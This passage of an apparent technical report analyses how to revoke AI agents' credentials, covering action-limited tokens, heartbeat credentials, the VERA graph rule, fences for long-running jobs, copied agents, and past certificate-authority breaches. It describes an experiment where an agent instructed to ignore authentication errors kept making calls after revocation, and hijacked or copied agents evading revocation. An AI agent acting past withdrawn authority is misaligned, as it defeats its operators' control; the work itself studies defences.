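The formula counts calls without accounting for the money at stake in each one. Thirty thousand catalogue searches might cost the retailer very little, while a single call can send $4,900 worth of lamps to the wrong warehouse.

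### Limiting actions instead of time

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes a credential that expires after a certain number of actions. Vladyslav Parakhin, a data engineer at the identity company Okta, compares a token to a processor's own copy of shared data, which the processor can keep using after the original has changed. He calculates how many actions an agent can take after its authority has been withdrawn, and simulates a sales agent that makes 100 calls per tick (a unit of time).

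| Method | Limit on calls after revocation | Calls in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Token expires after 60 ticks | Rate × lifetime | 6,000 |
| Agent checks its status every 23 ticks | Rate × (network delay + time between checks) | 2,400 |
| Authority notifies the agent, which takes 5 ticks | Rate × network delay | 500 |
| Token expires after 50 actions | 50 | 50 |

The action limit allows 1/120 as many calls as the 60-tick token, and a faster agent would use up its 50 actions sooner. Parakhin ran each version ten times, but this scenario contains nothing random, so the runs only repeat the same calculation. The exact match he reports for the status checks assumes a network delay of one tick, although the scenario specifies five.

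His other scenarios are less clear-cut. With ten slower payment agents, the action limit allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorised operations, compared with 29.9 under ordinary expiry. In the third scenario, the action limit did 184 times better than expiry, but the token lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation lasted 300, so the token could not expire before the simulation ended.

The limit of 50 covers only actions taken after revocation. Until someone detects the problem and revokes agent 17's authority, the agent gets another 50 actions whenever it asks. The limit applies to each permission separately, so ten agents with one each could take 500 actions between them. It also depends on an honest count. Parakhin's published algorithm has the agent keep the count, and a hijacked agent might ignore it. The freight company could keep the count instead, but if other companies accept the same token,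 they need a shared count, just as agents with a shared budget do.

An agent must contact the authority for each renewal, so lowering the limit from 50 actions to 10 means contacting it five times as often. Parakhin accepts that an attacker could pick the most damaging 50 actions, and that revocation doesn't erase what an agent has already read. He recommends against time-limited credentials for agents that make more than about ten calls a second. But a thief could save a token that has only an action limit and use it months later, so it would be safer to set both an action limit and a time limit.

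### Revocations that don't arrive

Parakhin's simulation delivers every notification after a fixed delay, but in a real network a message can get stuck without the sender knowing. Liu, Yu and Zhang tested this in a 2026 conference paper, *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, using eight gateways, which are programs that check an agent's authority before letting it use a tool. Liu and Yu also designed the co-signed delegation graph.

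An identity server sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver had to pass it on to four gateways. The experimenters then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still stored and confirmed the revocation, so it appeared complete at the identity server. The four gateways had not received it and let through 112 of the 225 test calls. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. About half the calls got through because the experimenters chose to cut off half the gateways, so the result doesn't mean that half of all revocations fail.

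Another test used a working language-model agent. After normal revocations, the agent made 31 more calls, and the gateways refused all of them. With the link cut, it made 344 more calls, 145 of which changed files or database records.

Liu and colleagues would call a revocation complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and separate records show no further effects during an agreed period. A company can check this for gateways it knows about, but the retailer may have no list of everyone who accepts agent 17's credential. If the revocation message never reaches a gateway, P has no upper limit, and the credential keeps working there until it expires.

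### Heartbeat credentials

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, removes the need for a message. His preprint deals with a parent agent that creates child agents to help it. The children's credentials work only while the parent keeps sending signed proofs, called heartbeats, that it is still running. Suppose agent 17 has twenty helpers:

1. Every ten seconds, agent 17 signs the number of the current ten-second period and sends this heartbeat to its helpers.
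2. When a helper contacts the freight company, it receives a random number. It signs that number together with the latest heartbeat, and sends both signatures with its credential.
3. The freight company checks the signatures, confirms that the helper's credential is tied to agent 17's heartbeat key, and refuses any heartbeat more than three periods old.

The freight company needs only its own clock and agent 17's public heartbeat key, which it must have stored beforehand. The retailer withdraws the helpers' authority by stopping agent 17.

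If agent 17 signs a heartbeat at 12:00:00 and the retailer stops it a moment later, the freight company accepts that heartbeat during the same period and the next three, so until 12:00:40. In general:

time until refusal ≤ maximum heartbeat age + interval between heartbeats + clock error

The delay here is 30 + 10 seconds, plus any clock error. At 100 calls a second, the helpers could make 4,000 calls after the shutdown, compared with 30,000 on the five-minute token. Deochake claims a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, but he compares 40 seconds with a one-hour token whose status nobody checks. The improvement over a five-minute token is 7.5-fold.

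Saurabh Deochake of the security company SentinelOne tested the design with agents running on the language model GPT-4o-mini. He gave five agents tasks and then shut down their parent. With ordinary OAuth tokens, the agents made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds he measured, and their tokens were still valid for almost an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls over 11.9 seconds and then none, within the test's 20-second bound. Both groups made about four calls a second, far fewer than the 100 a second in the examples above.

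In another test, he told an agent to ignore all authentication errors and keep working after revocation. The agent made 20 more calls despite software that screens prompts and outputs. With heartbeats, the agent still tried, but all ten attempts failed. When he shut down the top agent in a four-level group of 49, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds. The checks added 0.71% to the time the agents took to complete five ordinary tasks.

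Deochake ran these tests on his own system, and some of the numbers are slightly inconsistent. In one test with three levels, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, although the stated bound was 8. He also reports that the time a thief kept access fell 295-fold, from 3,600 seconds to 13.2, but those figures give a reduction of about 273-fold. Neither error changes the overall result. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), a later preprint, says the design can revoke whole hierarchies, subject to its assumptions about timing and keys.

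If agent 17 crashes or loses its connection, the freight company will refuse all twenty helpers within about 40 seconds, as if the retailer had revoked them. Occasional lost messages matter less, since losing 10% of heartbeats in Deochake's simulation caused only 0.15% of honest requests to fail. Agent 17 could sign heartbeats in advance to cover an outage, but the helpers could then keep using them after the retailer had shut agent 17 down.

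If the freight company's clock is 30 seconds slow, the company accepts helpers for up to 70 seconds after the shutdown. If the clock is fast, the company may refuse helpers whose parent is working normally.

In the worst case, a compromised parent keeps sending heartbeats, and its helpers' credentials stay valid until someone tells every relying party to stop accepting agent 17's heartbeat key. That message can get stuck like any other. Deochake recommends storing the key in secure hardware. This prevents an attacker from copying the key, but an attacker who controls agent 17 may still be able to use the hardware to sign heartbeats. The retailer could send the heartbeats from a separate computer instead, but it would still have to detect the attack before stopping them. Deochake says his time limit doesn't include the time needed to detect an attack.

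The design also can't reliably remove a single helper. Agent 17 is supposed to stop sending heartbeats to that helper, but every helper gets the same heartbeat, so the excluded helper can use a copy from another. The next section covers which agents should lose their authority.

### When a peer withdraws an endorsement

A peer can withdraw an endorsement at any time. In the earlier GnuPG example, the carpenter's key had exactly the three marginal signers it needed to be valid. If the warehouse, one of those signers, revokes its signature, the key should no longer be valid. But the freight company's software will keep counting all three signatures until it gets an updated copy of the key, and it is not required to check for one by any set time. GnuPG also ignores other people's signatures from public key servers by default, so the freight company may have to get the update from the warehouse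 or from the carpenter, who has little reason to send it.

ERC-8004 publicly marks reviews as withdrawn, but a website that calculated an agent's rating before a withdrawal will show the old rating until it recalculates.

Peers could send withdrawals to one another directly, but some might never arrive. Deochake simulated 100 agents that passed heartbeats on to randomly chosen peers. When each agent forwarded them to three others, about 11% of the agents never received any; when each forwarded them to five, every agent received some. An agent that misses heartbeats loses access, which is inconvenient but safe, whereas a relying party that misses a withdrawal keeps accepting the bad agent. Deochake assumed that every agent forwards messages honestly, but a dishonest peer could block withdrawals that affect its allies.

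Expiry dates also help. If the warehouse's signature lasts 30 days, the freight company's software will stop counting it after that, even if the software never received the withdrawal. But each month the warehouse has to renew every endorsement it still stands by, and an honest carpenter could lose his standing because someone there forgot to renew his.

### Who may revoke, and how they can misuse it

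The power to revoke a credential depends on how the companies involved are organised. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. A single organisation that governs every agent can act on its own. Organisations that share an environment and its rules can't act alone in the same way. The open internet has no central authority, so agents there depend on public infrastructure and collective action.

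The retailer can withdraw the authority it gave agent 17, and a CA can revoke a certificate it issued. The freight company can refuse agent 17 on its own at any time, but that doesn't protect other companies. To get the certificate revoked, the freight company has to complain to the CA. If the retailer runs its own CA, the complaint goes to the retailer, which benefits from agent 17's orders.

A CA should check such complaints, because a competitor could make one up. If someone reports that agent 17's private key has been stolen, the CA can ask them to sign a random number with that key. A correct signature proves that someone other than the retailer has the key, provided the report didn't come from the retailer. The CA has no equally simple test for a complaint that agent 17 doesn't pay its bills.

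A dishonest issuer can use revocation to shut down an honest business. It might revoke the certificates of all the retailer's agents on the busiest day of the year, perhaps because a competitor paid it to. Relying parties would obey the revocation because it was correctly signed. Fast revocation makes this worse, because a system built to stop hijacked agents in five seconds can stop the retailer's honest agents just as quickly.

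An issuer can still withdraw a short-lived credential by refusing to renew it and saying that its server is down. If agent 17's certificate lasts ten minutes, the agent will be without a valid certificate within ten minutes, and the retailer will have no signed revocation to show a court. With a longer-lived certificate, the issuer would have to publish its decision to cut the agent off before the certificate expired. The retailer therefore has to weigh the risk that a thief uses its credential against the risk that its own issuer withdraws it unfairly, and a shorter lifetime reduces only the risk from theft.

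A dishonest issuer can also refuse to revoke a bad agent. It could answer every status check with "good", or tell the freight company "good" and everyone else "revoked". A published list makes the second trick easier to catch, because relying parties can compare their copies. They can also keep their own lists of agents to refuse, but the issuer can give the same fraudster a new name and a new certificate. The freight company may then have to stop accepting all of the issuer's certificates, which would also cut off every honest agent it has certified.

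## Which agents lose authority when one delegation is withdrawn?

Withdrawing a single delegation can also cut off honest agents. The agent that loses it may have authorised others, some of which may also have permission from another source.

Suppose the lamps are waiting at the port as shipment 881. The port releases goods if either the buyer or the seller agrees, so it accepts two trust anchors, the retailer's key and the lamp maker's key. Each arrow below means that one party has authorised another to take goods out of the shipment:

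```
Retailer ----> Agent 17 ----> Inspection agent ----> Laboratory agent
                  |
                  v
            Booking agent ----> Trucking agent
                  ^
                  |
Lamp maker --> Export agent
```

Agent 17 and the inspection agent belong to the retailer, and the export agent belongs to the lamp maker. The booking agent, the trucking agent and the laboratory agent each belong to a different outside company. Agent 17 and the export agent independently authorise the booking agent.

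### Revoking too much or too little

The retailer finds a cheaper carrier and withdraws the link from agent 17 to the booking agent. The lamp maker hasn't withdrawn anything and still wants the booking agent to collect the cartons. The obvious response to the retailer's withdrawal is to revoke the booking agent and everything below it, including the trucking agent, but that would also stop the lamp maker's collection. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) call this over-revocation in their preprint *VERA*.

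Revoking every agent below a withdrawn delegation is correct if each agent has only one authoriser. Ordinary certificate hierarchies mostly work this way, because one CA signs each certificate. With cross-signing, however, a CA that has certificates from two roots can lose one and still be valid under the other.

The opposite mistake is under-revocation. Suppose the retailer withdraws the link from agent 17 to the inspection agent. The retailer's server revokes the inspection agent, but the laboratory agent is in another company's records, which the server never reaches. The laboratory agent can keep removing lamps, even though its only authority came through the inspection agent. Liu and colleagues point out that revocation in common systems stops at this kind of boundary. OAuth, for example, revokes a token at the server that issued it.

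### VERA's rule

The rule in *VERA* compares the graph before and after the withdrawal:

agents to revoke = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

G is the graph and e is the withdrawn link. "Reach" means every agent you can get to from a trust anchor by following the arrows, and the backslash means "except". An agent therefore loses its authority only if every path to it from a trust anchor used the withdrawn link.

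Suppose the retailer shuts down agent 17 by withdrawing its own link to it. All six agents were reachable before. Afterwards, the export, booking and trucking agents are still reachable from the lamp maker, but the other three lose their authority.

| Withdrawn link | Revoke everything below | Revoke only the retailer's own agents | VERA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 17 to booking agent | Booking, trucking | Nobody | Nobody |
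| Agent 17 to inspection agent | Inspection, laboratory | Inspection | Inspection, laboratory |
| Retailer to agent 17 | Agent 17 and the four agents below it | Agent 17, inspection | Agent 17, inspection, laboratory |

The calculation takes two passes through the graph. Two agents can't stay authorised just by authorising each other, because neither would be reachable from a trust anchor. The software has to apply the rule to each permission separately. If the retailer alone had allowed the booking agent to pay storage fees, the booking agent should lose that permission but keep its permission to collect the cartons.

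### Two withdrawals at once

Suppose the freight company loses its operating licence. The retailer withdraws agent 17's link to the booking agent, and the lamp maker withdraws the export agent's link at the same moment. Two programs process the withdrawals separately, each starting from the original graph. Either withdrawal alone leaves the booking agent with permission from the other customer, so both programs correctly report that nobody should lose authority because of that withdrawal alone, and the unlicensed company keeps its access.

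The software has to remove both links before it looks for paths, or process the withdrawals one at a time and leave the first link out of the second calculation. Either way, neither the booking agent nor the trucking agent is reachable at the end, so both lose their authority.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 39,991 sets of two to four links in random graphs. Combining the separate answers for each link missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets. They expect the problem to matter most when a company withdraws many links at once because someone has stolen a key.

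### Checking the answer

The port may want to check a revocation itself, because a rival carrier could try to get the booking agent shut out. The rival could show the port the retailer's genuine withdrawal but not the lamp maker's permission. VERA prevents this by having each agent's company sign a full list of the delegations its agent has accepted. If the rival leaves one out, its list won't match the signed one. In a test, the software rejected all 40 such attempts.

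The port also needs a signed roster of every agent that had the permission, so that nobody can drop an agent from the calculation. In VERA, the federation (the group of participating companies) signs the roster. Companies that share a certificate authority could ask that authority to sign it, but an open peer network may have no one who knows all the members. The check covers only withdrawals that have reached the port, and VERA doesn't handle a company that signs contradictory records.

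*ResidualAuth* (2026) shows why storing one valid path per agent isn't enough, although it would be simpler. Suppose the retailer has directly authorised the booking agent, agent 17 and a manager's agent. The retailer then withdraws its links to the booking agent and agent 17, after which agent 17 tries to authorise the booking agent again. The new grant is valid if the manager's agent had also authorised agent 17, and invalid otherwise. The booking agent's original path is the same in both cases, so a port that had stored only that path couldn't determine whether the new grant was valid.

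### Tests of the rule

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for combining several agents. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times, producing 500 traces with 2,000 delegations in total. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one authoriser.

They then withdrew 1,960 links, one at a time. Revoking everything below the link gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases, and revoking within one organisation did so in 49%. In 320 cases, the agent below the link had another authoriser. VERA's rule kept all of these agents, while revoking everything below the link removed them all.

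VERA's perfect score shows only that the software follows its own rule, because that rule defined the right answers. The runs were deterministic, so the 320 cases are probably 16 different withdrawals repeated 20 times each.

The stress tests used artificial graphs of 100 to 2,000 agents. In one family of graphs, revoking everything below a link always removed too many agents. The average excess ranged from about 6 agents in the smallest graphs to about 80 in the largest. In 200 other random graphs, the method removed too many agents for 63.5% to 100% of the links tested, depending on how the experimenters chose them.

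These tests prove that both mistakes happen whenever the graph has a certain shape, but not how often companies make them, because the researchers wrote the workflows and generated graphs with many shared agents. The closest thing to field evidence is their search of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers, which yielded 18 graphs they could analyse. Eight of those contained an agent with more than one incoming link. But the graphs only show which components can pass work to which, and don't record any withdrawals. Estimating how often the mistakes happen would require records of real withdrawals from working systems.

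### When the rule is wrong

VERA's rule assumes that any one authoriser is enough. If the port required both the buyer and the seller to agree, the booking agent should lose its permission as soon as either withdrew, but under the rule the agent would keep it. Liu and colleagues say that policies of this kind need a different calculation. Under GnuPG's default, too, one authoriser may not be enough, since the carpenter's key became invalid when the warehouse withdrew, although two paths remained. The rule suits delegation better than it suits this kind of peer endorsement.

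If someone steals the booking agent's key, withdrawing agent 17's link isn't enough, because the thief can still use the lamp maker's permission. The port has to refuse the key itself, whoever authorised it. The trucking agent then loses its authority too, unless someone other than the booking agent has authorised it.

The rule also gives agents a reason to collect spare authorisers. A freight company that expects the retailer to drop it could persuade a careless exporter to authorise its booking agent as well. The retailer's withdrawal would then have no effect at the port. Under the rule, a careless authoriser's permission counts as much as a careful one's, so the port has to decide whose permission to accept.

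### Jobs already under way

Even a correct list of the agents to revoke doesn't cover work they have already started. For example, agent 17 might ask the trucking firm on Monday evening to send a truck at six the next morning. At midnight the retailer cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and confirms that its program has exited. The request is still in the trucking firm's queue, so the truck sets off at six at the retailer's expense.

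Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a way to confirm that withdrawn authority can no longer cause anything new. They call this state quiescence. Their preprint describes a procedure with four main parts:

1. The retailer retires the current version of its grant in a permanent ledger. Nobody can issue or pass on authority under that version any more. Zhu and Wang call this the cut.
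2. Every service that can take a final action, such as releasing goods or charging an account, installs a fence. From then on it refuses new requests that rely on the retired version.
3. Each service accounts for the relevant requests it accepted before its fence was in place.
4. The services match every message between them with exactly one outcome, which can be accepted, refused or expired.

The last part deals with messages in transit. The freight company and the trucking firm could both truthfully report that they have no unfinished work if the freight company has just sent a message that the trucking firm hasn't yet received. A truck could still set off when the message arrives.

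If any evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", no matter how long the retailer waits. The procedure also doesn't undo anything. A service may accept a job after the cut but before its own fence is in place, and the record will show that it did.

Zhu and Wang are stricter than VERA about agents with a second authoriser. Suppose the booking agent is collecting cartons on the retailer's authority when the retailer withdraws it. VERA would leave the booking agent authorised through the lamp maker. Zhu and Wang also want the job explicitly moved to the lamp maker's authority, without changing what it involves. Otherwise, the booking agent could keep using the retailer's authority while citing the lamp maker's permission as justification. If the job needed both companies' agreement, it can't be moved.

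They tested the design in 17 cases. In the main comparison, a separate program had already scheduled an action before the controller tried to stop it:

| What the controller did | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 of 2 |
| Retired the authority without a fence | 1 of 1 |
| Retired the authority and installed a fence | 0 of 2 |

The fence also held after a restart and against a program with an out-of-date copy of the ledger. All of this ran locally, with no outside companies or network services, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not its use between businesses. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which measured how poorly agent frameworks enforce cancellation, compares its fence to the version counters that distributed systems have long used. The technique is well established, but getting every service to install a fence is harder, and any service that won't install one leaves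 the retailer without a confirmation.

### When is a revocation finished?

Companies also need to know which confirmation to wait for. Liu and colleagues, whose gateway experiment appeared earlier, count a revocation as complete only at the last of six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system queues a message.
3. The receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores it.
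5. Every gateway enforces it.
6. No further harmful action takes effect during a set period.

The researchers checked three definitions of "finished" against eight test cases, only one of which was finished. Stopping at stage 4 gave seven false confirmations. Stopping at stage 5 gave five, in some cases because an action had already gone through or nobody had checked for one. Waiting for stage 6 gave none. The eight cases came from the researchers' own test suite, so the counts are weak evidence about other systems, but the cases show why confirmation from every gateway isn't sufficient.

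A second delivery route may not help either. Once the receiver has acknowledged the message, the sender treats it as delivered and won't send it again, even if a gateway never got it. Liu and colleagues suggest that missing confirmations from gateways should trigger a repair.

### Copies and restored versions

Unlike employees, agents can also be copied. Suppose agent 17 has 3,000 dollars left to spend and the retailer starts two copies of it for a busy day. If each copy inherits the full allowance, together they can overspend, as the booking and packing agents could with their separate limits. If the retailer later revokes the original, a copy on a disconnected machine may keep a credential that still looks valid.

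*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, also by Zhu and Wang, treats each copy or new version as a separate agent with its own identity. When agent 17 splits, it loses its authority in the same step that gives the copies theirs, and the copies' budgets can't total more than 3,000 dollars. In the version Zhu and Wang built, only one copy can receive permission for each type of action, such as releasing goods.

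Each copy's record includes all its ancestors. To revoke agent 17 and everything derived from it, the retailer adds agent 17 to a permanent list. Every protected action has to pass through a program called a broker, which checks whether the agent or any of its ancestors is on the list. The retailer doesn't have to find the disconnected copy, because the broker will refuse it when it next tries to act. This doesn't help with a company that accepts the copy's credential without going through the broker.

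Restoring an old version raises a similar problem. If an update makes agent 17 unreliable, the retailer might bring back last week's version, which is identical to the agent that held last week's credential. In Zhu and Wang's design, the restored agent still gets a new identity and needs new approval. It doesn't regain money already spent or permissions the retailer has since withdrawn.

A restored agent may also have no record of its earlier actions. If the retailer restores agent 17 from a state saved just before it paid a port fee, it may pay again. The software in *ACRFence* (2026) logs irreversible actions outside the agent and uses a language model to compare new requests with the log. If agent 17 repeats the payment, it gets the recorded reply and no money moves. If it tries to pay someone else, the software blocks the payment until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of the task.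 The software also warns the agent before the agent reuses a spent credential. The protection depends partly on how accurately the language model matches requests that mean the same thing. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), the evidence for this threat is a proof of concept and a survey of reported issues, so its frequency is unknown.

Zhu and Wang tested their rules for copies and versions on 32 cases, 14 that the software should allow and 18 that it should refuse. They compared their design with simplified versions of other approaches:

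| Approach | Correct decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Accept any agent whose session is still open | 14 |
| Accept only an exact copy of the approved agent | 18 |
| Revoke along delegation links | 23 |
| Check each new version against a fixed limit | 29 |
| Zhu and Wang's full design | 32 |

The fixed limit came close, but it let copies duplicate authority and missed two cases involving revoked ancestors or restored versions. Zhu and Wang chose the cases and wrote the simplified rivals, so the ranking is weaker evidence than the individual failures. They also shut the program down at 16 different points during a handover from an old version to a new one, and it always recovered with exactly one version active.

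They then connected the design to two public systems for agents that change their own code, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both times, the broker accepted the new version and refused the old one. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers scripted a single edit instead of running its full self-modification process. The prototype also doesn't authenticate whoever sends it a request, so it shows what the ledger would do with a genuine instruction from the retailer, but not how the ledger would detect a forged one.

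## What happens when a certificate authority is compromised or dishonest?

A public CA can by default certify any name, so a hacker who takes one over can impersonate companies that have never been its customers.

### A false certificate for agent 17

Suppose the freight company's software accepts 100 public CAs. One of them, Harbour CA, has a badly protected network. The retailer has never dealt with it. An attacker breaks in and then:

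1. generates a key pair of his own;
2. makes Harbour CA's server sign a certificate that ties his public key to the name lampshop.example/agent/purchasing-17, skipping the check of who controls the domain;
3. sends the certificate to the booking agent and orders a truck to take forty cartons of lamps from the port to a warehouse he has rented;
4. signs the booking agent's random number with his own private key.

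The booking agent finds nothing wrong. The signatures are genuine, the dates are current, and Harbour CA has the right to issue certificates and has no name constraint. Nobody has revoked the certificate, because nobody else knows it exists. The signature on the number verifies with the public key in the certificate. The truck leaves, and the bill goes to the retailer.

Meanwhile, the real agent 17 is working normally with its own certificate. Nothing in either certificate shows which one the retailer requested. The freight company could remember agent 17's old key and treat a different one as suspicious. That works for a party that keeps one key for years, but an agent with hourly certificates may change its key every hour.

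A bribed manager at Harbour CA could have signed the same certificate.

### How far each compromise reaches

The damage depends on which key the attacker can use:

| What the attacker controls | What he can forge | What stops him |
|---|---|---|
| A root CA | Any name, and new intermediate CAs | Every relying party removes the root |
| An unconstrained intermediate CA | Any name | The root revokes the intermediate, and relying parties find out |
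| Lampshop CA, constrained to lampshop.example | The retailer's agents | The same |
| A token-signing key | Any user or agent at the services that accept the key | Those services stop accepting the key |

A compromised root CA is the hardest to deal with because no CA above it can revoke it. The attacker can also create new intermediate CAs faster than anyone can find them.

A thief who steals a token-signing key could impersonate any agent whose tokens are signed with it. The key from the retailer's own authorisation server would expose the retailer's agents, while a key that a cloud company uses to sign tokens for thousands of customers would expose all of those customers' agents. Tying each token to its holder's private key doesn't help, because the thief can put his own public key in the tokens he forges.

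### One weak CA among a hundred

Suppose each of n unconstrained CAs has the same probability p of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. One CA stays safe with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that an attacker can forge any name he likes through at least one of them is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 100 CAs independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If the freight company accepts only Lampshop CA for the retailer's name, the chance that someone can forge a certificate for agent 17 is 0.1%. If it accepts Lampshop CA through a root, the chance is about 0.2%, because the root could also be compromised.

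These inputs are illustrative, not measured. CAs also don't fail independently, since they may use the same software or attract the same attacker. However their failures are related, the chance that at least one of 100 fails is between 0.1% (if they always fail together) and 10% (if no two ever fail together).

The retailer might be worse at protecting a CA than a specialist company, but in this example it would have to be about 95 times as likely to be hacked before the freight company did better by accepting all 100 CAs. Constraints don't make break-ins rarer. If 100 companies each run a constrained CA with the same p, there is still a 9.5% chance that at least one is hacked, but that hacker can impersonate only one company.

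### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA whose certificates browsers accepted worldwide. It also issued certificates for legally binding signatures and government services. Fox-IT investigated its compromise for DigiNotar and the Dutch interior ministry. According to the final report, *Black Tulip* (2012), an intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011. The CA servers were on a separate part of the network with no direct internet connection, but he reached them on 1 July by tunnelling through other machines. He issued his first false certificate on 10 July.

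The DigiNotar intruder didn't have to steal a private key to sign certificates. DigiNotar kept its keys in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures without revealing the key, and staff activated each key with a smartcard. Some of its CAs published revocation lists automatically, which requires an active key, and an intruder on the server could potentially use the same key to sign certificates. DigiNotar had no records of when staff had used the cards, although one card had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout.

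DigiNotar had a daily test that compared the certificates it had issued against its office records, but the test had stopped working. When staff repaired it on 19 July, it revealed the false certificates. They revoked the ones they found, discovered more over the next eight days, and hired a security company. By the end of July they thought the problem was over. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not promptly telling its customers or the authorities.

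They had missed a certificate that covered every address under google.com. For weeks, an attacker used it to intercept the traffic of Google users in Iran. On 28 August, 49 days after the first false certificate, an Iranian Gmail user asked on a support forum about a warning from Chrome. The certificate passed all the standard checks, but Chrome rejected it because of an extra check, known as pinning, that it made on certificates for Google's own sites.

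Fox-IT counted 298,140 internet addresses that had sent requests to DigiNotar's status server about the Google certificate, 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some older browsers didn't send these requests.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out others, because the intruder had taken over all eight CA servers, which also held the logs. He could have given a false certificate the serial number of a genuine one. DigiNotar therefore couldn't just revoke the false certificates and keep the rest. On 1 September it changed its status server to approve only certificates that matched its records, which in effect revoked any unknown ones. Two days later the Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company, and most browser makers that hadn't already done so followed. DigiNotar was bankrupt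 by 20 September.

DigiNotar's honest customers included ministries, lawyers and notaries. IEEE Spectrum described the effect on public services in its headline, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Microsoft held back its update removing DigiNotar for a week in the Netherlands, at the government's request, to give customers time to switch. The last government certificates weren't revoked until 28 September, and the tax administration kept using some of its certificates after November, with extra precautions.

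### Symantec and Entrust

DigiNotar was small enough to remove within weeks, but Google estimated that Symantec accounted for more than 30% of the web's valid certificates in 2015. That September, Google searched the public certificate logs and found a certificate for google.com that one of Symantec's brands had issued without permission. Symantec said its staff had been running tests. Further searches found more than 2,500 other test certificates, mostly for unregistered domains.

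After outsiders found more problems in 2017, Google concluded that Symantec had let partner companies issue certificates without proper supervision. Google proposed withdrawing trust in March 2017, but rejecting all the old certificates at once would have produced warnings on a large share of the web's secure sites. Chrome therefore kept accepting some of them until October 2018, 19 months after Google had judged Symantec unreliable.

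Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust in 2024, although there was no known break-in. Google cited years of rule violations and unkept promises to improve. Chrome continued to accept Entrust's existing certificates but refused any whose earliest timestamp from a Certificate Transparency log was after 11 November 2024. The log's timestamp was safer to use than the certificate's own date, which the CA writes and can falsify. In 2016, browser makers caught the Chinese CA WoSign backdating certificates to get around a rule change.

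| Response | Effect on honest customers | Effect on false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the known false ones | None | Unknown ones keep working |
| Refuse certificates issued after a set date | They must switch CAs at renewal | Those issued earlier work until they expire |
| Remove the CA immediately | Their sites or agents stop working | All of them stop working |

The second response suits a careless CA better than a hacked one. It is also easier for agents than it was for websites, because if every certificate lasts an hour, the old ones will all expire within an hour of relying parties refusing new ones. But the retailer needs an account with a second CA that the freight company accepts, or agent 17 will stop working when its last certificate expires.

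### The Microsoft key stolen by Storm-0558

In 2023, a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen token-signing key to read the email of senior US officials. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, a server signs a token that identifies the user, and the mail server uses it to open that user's mailbox. With the stolen key, the hackers could forge tokens without knowing anyone's password or passing a second login check.

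The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but the mail server also accepted its signatures for business and government accounts. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) quotes a US government review, which found that the key and this flaw together gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account". A name constraint would fail in the same way if the freight company's software didn't check it.

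Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and hadn't replaced it. TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed over security flaws that led to Chinese attack* attributes this to poor key rotation. When the review came out in April 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

The hackers had access by 15 May 2023, according to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says* (2024) describes how Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the State Department on 16 June, 32 days later. The department had spotted unusual activity in detailed mailbox logs, which Microsoft sold at extra cost, so many other customers couldn't have made the same discovery.

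CIO Dive reports that the hackers stole about 60,000 State Department emails. In total, they reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. The official investigation, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), concluded that the attack was preventable.

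Many companies use similar tokens for their agents. Unlike web certificates, these tokens don't appear in any public log, so the retailer can't search for forged ones. It has to rely on the records of the services that accepted them.

### How Certificate Transparency works

Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency in the years after the DigiNotar break-in. It is a system of public logs that lets domain owners look for certificates they didn't request. For a website, it works like this:

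1. The CA sends at least two logs a pre-certificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate but which browsers don't accept.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp. This is a promise to publish the entry within a fixed period, typically 24 hours.
3. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate. The major browsers reject certificates without them.
4. Each log adds the entry to a tree of digests and signs the digest at the top, called the tree head.
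5. Monitors download the new entries and alert domain owners to certificates for their names.
6. The domain owner checks whether it requested the certificate. If it didn't, it asks the CA to revoke it.

The tree lets others check the log without downloading all of it. Suppose a log has four certificates, A, B, C and D. It computes a digest of each, then combines A's and B's digests into a new digest, AB, and C's and D's into CD. Finally, it combines AB and CD into the tree head.

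An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. If the log holds four certificates, A to D, it proves that C is included by sending D's digest and AB, the combined digest of A and B. The verifier computes C's digest, combines it with D's to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result matches the signed tree head, C is in the log. In a log of a billion certificates, a proof needs about 30 digests.

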